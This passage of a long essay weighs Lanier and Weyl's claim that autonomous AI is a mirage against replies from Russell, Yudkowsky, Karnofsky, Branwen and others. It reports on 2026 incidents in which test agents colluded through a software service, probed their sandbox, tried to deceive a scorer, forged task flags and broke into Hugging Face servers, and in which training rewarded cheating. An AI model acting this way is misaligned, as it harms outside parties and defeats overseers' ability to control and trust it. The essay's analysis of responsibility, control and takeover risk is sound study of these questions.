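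All three depend on the stronger forecast that Lanier and Weyl call a mirage, and nobody has taken over a country in this way. But the argument doesn't require AI to replace everyone, since each person a ruler no longer needs is one fewer who can refuse orders. The Chinese police agencies that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers. Anyone who relies on AI to seize power also has to trust it not to keep that power for itself.

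Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to set rules for the official use of AI, require military systems to obey the law, and buy those systems from more than one supplier. They do not ask developers to give up on autonomous systems. Both they and Anthropic expect very powerful systems, but Anthropic argues that keeping them in fewer hands reduces the risk, while Davidson and colleagues think the risk is that too few people will control them.

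The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. If autonomous AI is an illusion, publishing the weights does little harm and weakens the largest companies. If the systems could help someone design a weapon, publishing the weights gives that help to every small group that wants it, while keeping them secret gives it to the laboratory alone. Sharing access among institutions that can check one another is a compromise between these dangers.

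The deeper difference is that Lanier and Weyl think ordinary people get their power from being needed and paid, while in the future that Davidson and colleagues describe, nobody needs most people's work. People would have lost the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson wanted to preserve, and the owners of the AI systems could stop any payment for data. Legal limits on who controls those systems would have to be in place before that happens, while companies and governments still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

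## Replies from people who expect autonomous superhuman AI

Few people who expect autonomous AI to succeed, as Davidson and colleagues do, have replied directly to the Wired essay. Weyl pointed Scott Alexander to it in their 2021 exchange, but they continued to argue mostly about technocracy. Others had already answered Lanier's essays of 2000 and 2014, which made much the same case with less politics. A separate debate about whether advanced AI should be a tool or an agent covers most of the remaining issues.

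### Names and capabilities

Lanier wrote "The Myth of AI" after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that intelligent machines could threaten humanity. Lanier proposed that AI does more harm "as a fake thing" than it would if it were real, because the idea of AI brings religious thinking into a technical field. Edge published his essay with comments from other scientists, including Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the leading AI textbook.

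Russell began with a case from nuclear physics in which an expert's opinion had no effect on the physical facts. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, dismissed hopes of drawing power from it as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street, and in March 1939 he saw neutrons split uranium in his own experiment.

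Russell offered the story as a warning about confident denials and said that it proved nothing about AI. That caution is necessary because he chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong. Experts' denials and enthusiasts' promises are both weak evidence. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that engineers would learn to control fusion within two decades, but no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

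The argument that Russell did rely on has nothing to do with consciousness or evil intent. It concerns the quality of decisions. People give a system an objective, the system finds actions that score well on it, and the objective leaves out something people care about. Suppose a program divides 100 hectares between wheat, *w*, and forest, *t*, and its objective *f* counts only the wheat:

maximise f(w), subject to w + t = 100

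If more wheat always scores higher, the answer is *w* = 100 and *t* = 0. This result requires no hostility to trees, only that they compete with wheat for land and that no term in the objective protects them. Russell wrote more generally that a system that optimises a function of some variables will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. He added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

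The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe, also replied that month. A footnote in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* answers Lanier's claim that the danger of a killer drone lies in the drone, whoever or whatever directs it. The footnote objects that this is like saying humans rule the planet because of their "actuators", the parts that act on the physical world, and not because of their intelligence, even though chimpanzees also have good hands.

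Lanier is still right about his own example, since a law that keeps cheap killer drones off the market protects people from both terrorists and software. But a capable system may not need its own weapon if it can persuade people, pay them or break into their computers, and regulators can't restrict those methods the way they can restrict drones.

MIRI's reply also makes it harder to describe its members as believers awaiting the end of days, because they expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. Those scientists' median estimates were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. MIRI wanted safety work to begin early because it thought the work would take decades.

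Lanier's best answer is that Russell and MIRI described a machine nobody had built. In 2014 he wrote that no algorithm was good enough "for the time being" to run the drones, which was true. But with that qualification, his claim is about timing rather than about what AI is. Today's language models also fit Russell's description only loosely, because nobody writes down a single objective for them to maximise. However, reinforcement learning does reward them for scores that people chose, and the robot that flipped over a red Lego block showed the fault Russell described on a small scale.

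Both replies hold regardless of what people call the machines, but neither addresses Lanier and Weyl's complaints about credit and money. Russell shared one of their conclusions. He thought the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that provably serves human values, which presupposes that researchers choose the goal.

### Does a human source set a ceiling?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence, was one of the people Lanier had in mind in his 2000 manifesto. Lanier's main technical objection was that software stays brittle however fast the hardware gets. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that hardware was not enough and proposed the human brain as a source for the software.

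Kurzweil estimated that the human genome, without its many repeated sequences, holds about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. Yet it produces a brain with some 100 trillion connections, which would take about a million times as much space to list. He concluded that the genome must specify a process and not a finished design. The wiring starts out partly random and organises itself as the person meets the world. An engineer who understood the process, he argued, could build an intelligent machine without writing out its knowledge line by line, and the machine would not have the brittleness of hand-written rules.

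A machine that matched human pattern recognition would also have advantages of its own. It could immediately copy what it had learned to another machine, its circuits would run at least ten million times faster than the connections between neurons, and its memory would be larger and more exact. Learning from humans would therefore not limit it to human ability. The persuasion experiments are consistent with this, since the AI beat champion debaters through speed and volume, using material that people had written.

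Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2020 performed roughly 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, about a thirtieth of what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough for the brain's tasks and a seven-hundredth of Kurzweil's 1999 estimate. Kurzweil also expected scientists to have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, but today's leading AI systems owe little to such models. Engineers did find a short recipe for systems that organise themselves, but those systems learned from text that people wrote.

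This difference helps Lanier's argument. Nobody would be owed royalties for a machine copied from the general plan of the brain, but identifiable writers might be owed them for a language model built from their work. They would be owed just as much if the model surpassed them all.

Lanier and Kurzweil also argued about prediction. Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) questioned whether exponential trends predict anything or merely connect milestones that someone has picked. Kurzweil replied that the curves became clearer as he added more points. In 2014 Lanier argued that knowing you are accelerating doesn't tell you when you will arrive if you don't know how far away the goal is.

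That is less of a problem than it sounds. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, and someone has underestimated the amount needed by a factor of *k*, the arrival date slips by

T × log₂ k

Kurzweil thought that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every year. At that rate, underestimating what the goal requires by a factor of a thousand would delay it by only ten years. But he thought that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, and at that rate the same mistake would delay it by sixty. Lanier's objection is therefore strongest if the goal requires good software, as he had argued it does.

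Kurzweil's sharpest complaint was that Lanier "just assumes his conclusion" that a computer can't be as subtle or as conscious as a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the same point in a filmed conversation with Lanier in 2008. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post introducing the video, covers IQ tests, Microsoft's animated paperclip as the purest expression of AI, and Yudkowsky's defence of the "ideology" of AI research, twelve years before that word appeared in the Wired title.

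*It's like poetry, they rhyme* includes part of the conversation. Lanier asked Yudkowsky to imagine a vast continuous field of numbers and one point separate from it. The field represented everything people can study by observation, and the point represented experience itself. Yudkowsky asked whether Lanier would lose or gain something if someone explained consciousness to him tomorrow. Lanier called the question absurd and said he didn't know what consciousness was but didn't think it was a machine. Yudkowsky replied that someone who doesn't know how a thing works can't be sure that nobody will ever explain it. Each thought the other was talking like a religious believer.

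Yudkowsky made the stronger logical case in that exchange, but whether computers can be conscious makes little difference to what they will be able to do. If consciousness stands outside everything observable, as Lanier said, it can't determine whether a program wins an argument or finds a bug, because people can observe both. Even if Lanier is right that no computer will ever have an experience, computers could still do most paid work.

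Lanier also made a more practical argument, that humanism makes people clearer-headed scientists than what he called the "Hard AI religion" does. Someone could test this by comparing software written by people with each outlook, but neither man offered such evidence. Yudkowsky answered that he considered himself a humanist.

### Tools that become agents

A person can expect AGI without wanting autonomous machines. Holden Karnofsky, who then jointly ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, took that position in a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used the example of Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one for a person to accept, change or ignore.

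Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. A tool explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so they could build an AGI that only explained its calculations. He thought such a system would have no wants and no reason to deceive anyone, and that AGI would most likely take this form.

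Lanier and Weyl could adopt nearly all of this. They would get software that serves people without having to assume that machines will never surpass anyone.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) first objects that most software acts without asking permission. A computer rearranges its memory without asking the user to click a button, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them because the others run out of sight. Developers add a human decision when the benefit justifies it, which it usually doesn't.

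The second objection is that a tool may not be able to explain its advice in a way people can check. If a chess computer tells you to move a pawn, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. A machine might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no biologist could confirm by thought alone that the protein will fold as promised. The person would still formally decide, but on trust. Rewarding the machine for being understood creates another problem. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine truthfully reports that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger would come back once somebody tried to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics.

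Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) adds an economic argument. Having a person approve each trade holds a firm back, just as the parts of research that AI can't do hold a laboratory back, and each human check becomes a greater disadvantage as the software improves. Customers also want results more than advice; for example, they would rather be taken to their destination than given directions.

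Branwen also argues that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it may choose only to answer. Its best possible result is therefore at least as good as a tool's, because it can choose from the same answers plus some actions. In practice, the extra actions help a system learn, since it can choose which examples to study, run an experiment, or spend longer on hard questions. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data, and enough time for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses.

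The proof is sound under those conditions, but it measures success by the system's own objective. It doesn't count the harm that actions may do to anyone outside the objective, as with the trees in the wheat field. A firm's decision about human review has the same gap. Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability *e*, a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the mistakes, each mistake costs *L*, and a review costs *c*. Review pays for itself when

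d × e × L > c

If a review costs $5 and catches half of all mistakes, and mistakes occur in 2% of cases, review is worthwhile when a mistake would cost the firm more than $500. If better software cuts the mistake rate to 0.2%, the threshold rises to $5,000, and the firm will stop reviewing decisions with less at stake. These thresholds count only the firm's own losses, so if most of the damage falls on other people, the firm will remove the reviewer too early unless the law makes it pay for that damage.

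Events since 2022 support Yudkowsky and Branwen more than Karnofsky, though Karnofsky was right about the beginning, when ChatGPT appeared as a tool that wrote text for a person to read. Turning such a model into an agent takes a short program that carries out the model's suggestion, gives it the result and asks for the next step. The separation between working out an action and acting on it reassured Karnofsky, but it also lets anyone automate the second step. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but much of what people write describes people pursuing goals, and Branwen later noted the further difficulty that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent.

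In 2025 and 2026 agents spread well beyond Copilot and the AI laboratories. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies seeing any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so firms seem to be adopting agents faster than they are learning to profit from them.

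The pressure toward agents is also weaker where mistakes have serious consequences and the law requires a person to be involved. Branwen conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintained that the pressure would never go away. Airliners first landed automatically with passengers on board in 1965, and sixty years later rules still require two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet.

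### Is humanism an ideology too?

Lanier and Weyl define AI as a belief that serves some interests, and the same could be said of their own belief. Lanier is a writer and musician, and data dignity would benefit people like him by crediting and paying the makers of text and music. Weyl designs markets and institutions, and data dignity would need many of them. Neither fact shows that they are wrong, just as the wealth of AI companies doesn't show that the belief in AGI is wrong.

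The label "humanist" doesn't distinguish the two sides either. In his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, which *It's like poetry, they rhyme* quotes at length, Lanier grouped his opponents into a single tribe that included AI researchers, the Linux community and supporters of Creative Commons licences. He compared them with the early Freudians and Marxists, who claimed a scientific basis and then invented fantasies. Linux volunteers would not have thought they shared a creed with people who expected superintelligence. The category is so broad that membership in it reveals little about what a person believes.

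In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that a sceptical view of language models leads its followers to treat open questions about what AI can do, now and later, as settled. He quotes four left-wing magazines that describe the models as systems that only predict or rearrange words, and the novelist Cory Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete". He traces this view to the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender and her co-authors, which has about 8,000 citations. He thinks the view may have been defensible in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys. He adds that people can dislike AI without ignoring it, and that only those who follow what it can do are in a position to resist it.

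Bender's own technique is an example of framing. She suggests replacing "AI" with "mathy maths" or SALAMI, an acronym for a dull technical description, and then asking whether the salami understands. The question sounds ridiculous, but so does asking whether a human brain understands if the brain is described as a three-pound lump of fat and water. An insulting name can mislead, just as a flattering one can.

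Kagan-Kans's criticism doesn't fully apply to Lanier and Weyl, who admire neural networks and never based their argument on word prediction. But like the magazines, they leave readers who accept their framing with no reason to check how the systems are improving.

Those who call AGI an ideology have a good answer: the two framings differ enormously in power. The belief in AGI steers companies that are raising tens of billions of dollars, while data dignity is backed by some essays, a foundation and a few experiments. The charge of ideology counts against both sides on the question of what is true, but it counts much more against the AI companies on the question of who is deciding what everyone else will live with.

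### Belief as a cause

Lanier's manifesto contained a stronger answer to those who say that autonomous AI is coming whatever people call it. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008), he wrote that treating technology as autonomous "is the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". On this view, predicting autonomous AI helps bring it about.

Computing power illustrates the mechanism. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year, while the cost of training them grew about 2.4-fold. If computation grew 4.5-fold, falling prices and better chips account for a factor of only 1.9 a year, and bigger budgets for the rest. Three years of growth at the full rate multiply the computation by about 90. With flat budgets, the same increase would take about seven years. The four-year difference is large, but it is an upper limit on how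 much belief in AGI sped up this growth, because some of the money would have come from companies that merely wanted better search or translation.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularized the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used the example of a sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe it will. Belief is enough to cause the failure because a bank's health depends partly on what people believe about it. Whether AGI is possible does not depend on what people believe. Kings paid alchemists for centuries without getting any gold, and money can likewise bring AGI sooner only if AGI is possible.

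Lanier and Weyl therefore have to choose between calling autonomous AI a mirage and saying that belief could bring it about. If belief could bring it about, their argument becomes a warning about a machine that people could build but are free not to. This second position seems much stronger, to believers and sceptics alike, and it fits what Lanier says about responsibility. Lanier could also hold that the prophecy fulfils itself in a lesser way, when employers and officials mistakenly organise the world as though autonomous AI existed.

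### The pauses of 2026

If autonomy is a design choice, builders should be able to choose against it, and in 2026 some of them did for a while. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

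OpenAI took a larger step in late September, after another agent got round the limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

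These decisions count against describing the technology as a force of nature, because managers decided which systems would run and the systems stopped. They also count against the claim that autonomous AI is a mirage, since OpenAI stopped its agents for doing things nobody had asked them to do.

Competition limited how long OpenAI could hold back. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. At the pace METR has measured, a laboratory that stands still for two weeks falls about 7% behind in the length of task its models can complete. After six months, its rivals' models can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. Any of these companies could recover from a two-week pause, but one that paused for six months might lose its place among the leaders.

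Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge, and according to Semafor the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suggests that Anthropic thinks competition limits its choices.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only one it could carry out alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. President Trump said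 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In 2014 Russell had written that nobody in the field was calling for the regulation of basic research, but twelve years later the heads of leading companies wanted a slower pace and could not arrange one among themselves.

Competition law also makes it harder to slow development, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal. A government that wants both a slower pace and less concentration would have to exempt safety agreements.

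Karnofsky had considered this race in 2012. Some people told him that programmers would build agents anyway to get ahead of other teams. He replied that anybody reckless enough to do so would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. A reader of his argument thought that people always build what they know how to build, and compared agents to the atomic bomb. Another answered that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built cobalt bombs, though he admitted that agents would need much less infrastructure and political will. The comparison suggests that restraint works when a weapon is useless to the states that could build it, but agents earn money from their first day.

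Autonomy is therefore a choice, though mostly one for governments and groups of companies. Lanier and Weyl addressed their essay to liberal democracies rather than individual firms, and the pauses suggest that this was the right audience.

### Between the two camps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree with neither side. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything over decades but remained tools that people controlled. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations adopting those products. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They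 also expect controlling AI systems to make up a growing share of human work.

This view keeps Lanier and Weyl's preference for human control and makes testable predictions. It predicted, for example, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is some evidence against this prediction but doesn't refute it, because a small donation is a mild sacrifice. The flat profits in McKinsey's survey fit the view's prediction of slow adoption well.

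The incidents of 2026 expose a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The argument relies on businesses to refuse systems that they can't control, because such systems lose money. But OpenAI's agents got out of control during testing and training, before any customer could refuse them. Slow adoption protects the public from bad products but does little about accidents inside the laboratory.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes from closer to Weyl's side. The two men and Zoë Hitzig designed quadratic funding, a way of dividing public money among projects that many people support a little. A project that receives contributions *c* gets a total of

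(Σ √c)²

from contributors and a matching fund together. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × 1)² = $10,000, while a single gift of $100 attracts nothing extra. The scheme belongs to plurality, the programme linked to Weyl and Audrey Tang of building technology for cooperation among diverse people.

Buterin nonetheless takes superintelligence seriously. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" he argued that AI differs from earlier inventions because it could displace humans as the most capable beings on the planet. He wanted developers to favour technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better vaccines and more secure software, without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. He doubted that AI would remain a tool under competition, and he thought that people might have to merge with machines through brain-computer interfaces to keep a real say in events.

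In January 2025 Buterin also proposed an emergency measure in case stronger liability rules for AI proved too weak. Governments could require large AI chips to stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission each week. In a crisis, this could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. It would pause every laboratory at once, which no company can arrange by itself. But it would work only if officials could find nearly all the chips, which is much easier while a few companies own most of them. Someone who shares Buterin's fears therefore has a reason to put up with some of the concentration that Lanier and Weyl want to end.

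## Who is responsible when AI agents act on their own

Lanier and Weyl object to describing AI as autonomous partly because it distracts from human responsibility. Lanier told UnHerd that many people would prefer "the mystical version" of AI because "it actually lets them off the hook". In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. This is a hard case for Lanier and Weyl's view because it can be truthfully described both as the conduct of autonomous agents and as the result of decisions by the people who trained, tested and supervised them.

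### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a weakness in software. A model that succeeds gets a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI cut the agents off from the internet and switched off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

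METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave notes for one another in a service for installing software, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours the group worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, but they held back the flags because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

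Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent coordinated much of the work and gave out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the software service, found login details that people had left in public, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their participation to wanting to help the group's research and being generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent described the others' actions as malicious and did not take part.

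OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's account makes the break-in at another company stranger, because OpenAI's test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents broke in to get round a rule that nobody was enforcing, when they could have submitted the flags they already had.

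"Recognised" and "wanted" are convenient words here and need not mean that the models experienced anything. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and that reasoning generally matched their next actions.

### What people decided

On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the files by attacking the software service and failed. Within days, other agents in training were leaving notes for one another in the same service. Around 26 May an internal team saw both the notes and agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI trained the research model during this period, which probably made the same trick more obvious to its agents in July.

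OpenAI's training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more over one training run.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the software service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. New notes appeared the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages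 at the time.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after its team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission.

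The choice of test mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

The actions of people at OpenAI are less well established than those of the agents, which METR checked. METR spent six days on the premises and had access to over a thousand transcripts, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong page about the report, thought these terms were too restrictive for the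 work to be called independent. The account of human decisions therefore rests on OpenAI's own word, which gives some support to Lanier and Weyl's complaint, even though OpenAI admitted a good deal.

### Which account explains more

One way to judge responsibility is to ask what would have prevented the attack. It would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the test switched off after 5 July, because no agents would have been running. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that giving the models ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Outsiders have not confirmed the figure, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

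But changing the agents would also have prevented the attack. A weaker model in the same environment would not have found a previously unknown flaw in commercial software, and the attack would not have happened if every agent had reasoned like the one that declined.

The agents' aims explain details that human decisions do not. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and no human decision explains why agents kept working after they had the right flags. They kept working because they expected a check that did not exist. An investigator who refused on principle to describe the agents as pursuing goals would have missed this. But the agents' aims do not explain why so many had impossible tasks, or why training had rewarded cheating.

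On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's test environment gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud systems. In a separate test that day, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents had been able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. The second model had different final training, but it ran in the same badly secured environment and also went out of bounds. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. Similar incidents at several companies make it unlikely that one team's carelessness is the whole cause. The companies may share training methods, or a habit of testing very capable agents in environments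 built for weaker ones.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, as well as how training and deployment produced those motives. Prevention requires both, because engineers need to know the motives to decide what to look for in the next test and the conditions that produced them to decide what to change.

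The June scanning counts against Lanier's claim, made to UnHerd, that people make worse decisions when they treat software as a new intelligence. OpenAI's staff seem to have made the opposite mistake by treating the scanning as a test behaving oddly and letting it run. They would probably have stopped it if they had thought of the agents as a large group pursuing an aim. The case also does not fit his 2014 claim, in "The Myth of AI", that AI would be less of a threat if it were real than it is as a fake. That claim is about harm from people's faith in the machine, but Hugging Face suffered because the agents could really break into its systems, and a sceptical staff would not have reduced their ability to do so. The claim still explains other harms well, such as those caused when an official trusts a worthless scoring program.

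Lanier's better comparison is the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed because a flight-control program pushed the nose down. He told UnHerd that the disaster came from "the surrounding stuff", meaning how Boeing sold the aircraft, what it withheld and how it trained pilots. He thinks the same will be true of AI. Much of the Hugging Face story fits his view, including the ignored alarm and the impossible tasks. But Boeing also had to change the program itself, which had relied on one sensor at a time, before the aircraft could fly again. OpenAI likewise plans to change both how it trains its models and how it contains them.

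### Whether a human can always answer

In January 2026 Lanier debated these questions with Ben Goertzel, the chief executive of SingularityNET, on the podcast The Ten Reckonings. Lanier argued that however autonomous an AI is, "some human has to be responsible for what it does". According to TechRadar's *'Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI'*, he reasoned that all human society and law rest on people being real, so assigning responsibility to technology would be immoral and would undo civilisation.

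Goertzel thinks humans need not keep their special moral standing as AI changes. In *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*, Salmon (2026) quotes him as saying that "morally privileging our own species over other complex self-organising systems is stupid". He thinks society can choose to recognise an AI as an autonomous agent, and that well-designed rules would keep this choice from undoing civilisation. He also wants developers to give AI compassion, teach it why harm matters instead of only blocking harm, and run it in a decentralised way with wide participation. His alliance of companies sells decentralised AI infrastructure, though this doesn't make him wrong.

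The debate combines three questions: whether a machine acts without direction, whether it matters morally, and who is responsible for what it does. A dog acts on its own and can suffer, and its owner is still liable when it bites somebody. So Lanier can be right about responsibility even if Goertzel is right about the other two questions, and Lanier doesn't need to deny that AI can be autonomous.

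There is a serious argument that autonomy does break the link. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. It seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control, and a machine that learns may do things its makers could not have predicted. If the machine cannot properly be blamed either, nobody is left to blame. Criminal law has a similar gap. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

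OpenAI could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but by 5 July it knew that agents in this test had seized administrator control of an internal system. A court can find a company negligent for restarting such a test without proof that it foresaw the exact victim.

People can also be legally liable for damage that was not their fault. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The court made him pay, though he had not been careless, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. The rule applies to AI agents that escape from a test at least as easily as it does to water. It closes the responsibility gap for compensation but not for blame, since an owner can be liable without having done anything wrong.

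Holding the agents themselves responsible would achieve little. Most of the runs in the attack had ended by the time anyone connected them with OpenAI, and the agents had no money to compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its parameters as a precaution, not as a punishment that anyone expected the model to learn from. Goertzel might point out that the law already treats companies as persons and could do the same for AI systems. But companies have assets that a court can seize. An AI system with legal personality and no assets would mainly protect whoever set it up.

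Lanier's demand that a human be held responsible may put the blame on the wrong person. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. At OpenAI, the staff on call on 27 June would be the obvious people to blame, but they did not choose the test, design the training or set the pace of work. Officials have so far focused on the company. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

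Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the responsible party owns. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. But a company with only $100 million to lose would save just $500,000 a year in expected losses, so it would have a financial reason to skip the precaution. Larger companies have more to lose, but anybody can run an open-weight model, and many of the people who do own little. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents.

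Insurance would not cover the AI takeover that some people fear, because courts would have to survive it to award damages. A person can be fully responsible for an AI system and still lose control of it. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the Hugging Face investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one. Lanier's rule gives developers a reason to be careful, but governments would also need rules that apply before an irreversible accident happens.

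Goertzel's preference for decentralised AI has a drawback here as well. OpenAI could stop all training and use of the research model on 25 July because it controlled every copy. If thousands of strangers had been running it jointly, there would have been no one in charge to contact, and each could have said that someone else was responsible.

### Lanier's approach to safety

Lanier declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it mystified the technology. He asked how anyone could regulate an alien entity or define the harm it does. The Hugging Face case suggests that defining the harm is easier than he thought, since breaking into someone's computers is the same harm whether we call the intruder an entity or a program.

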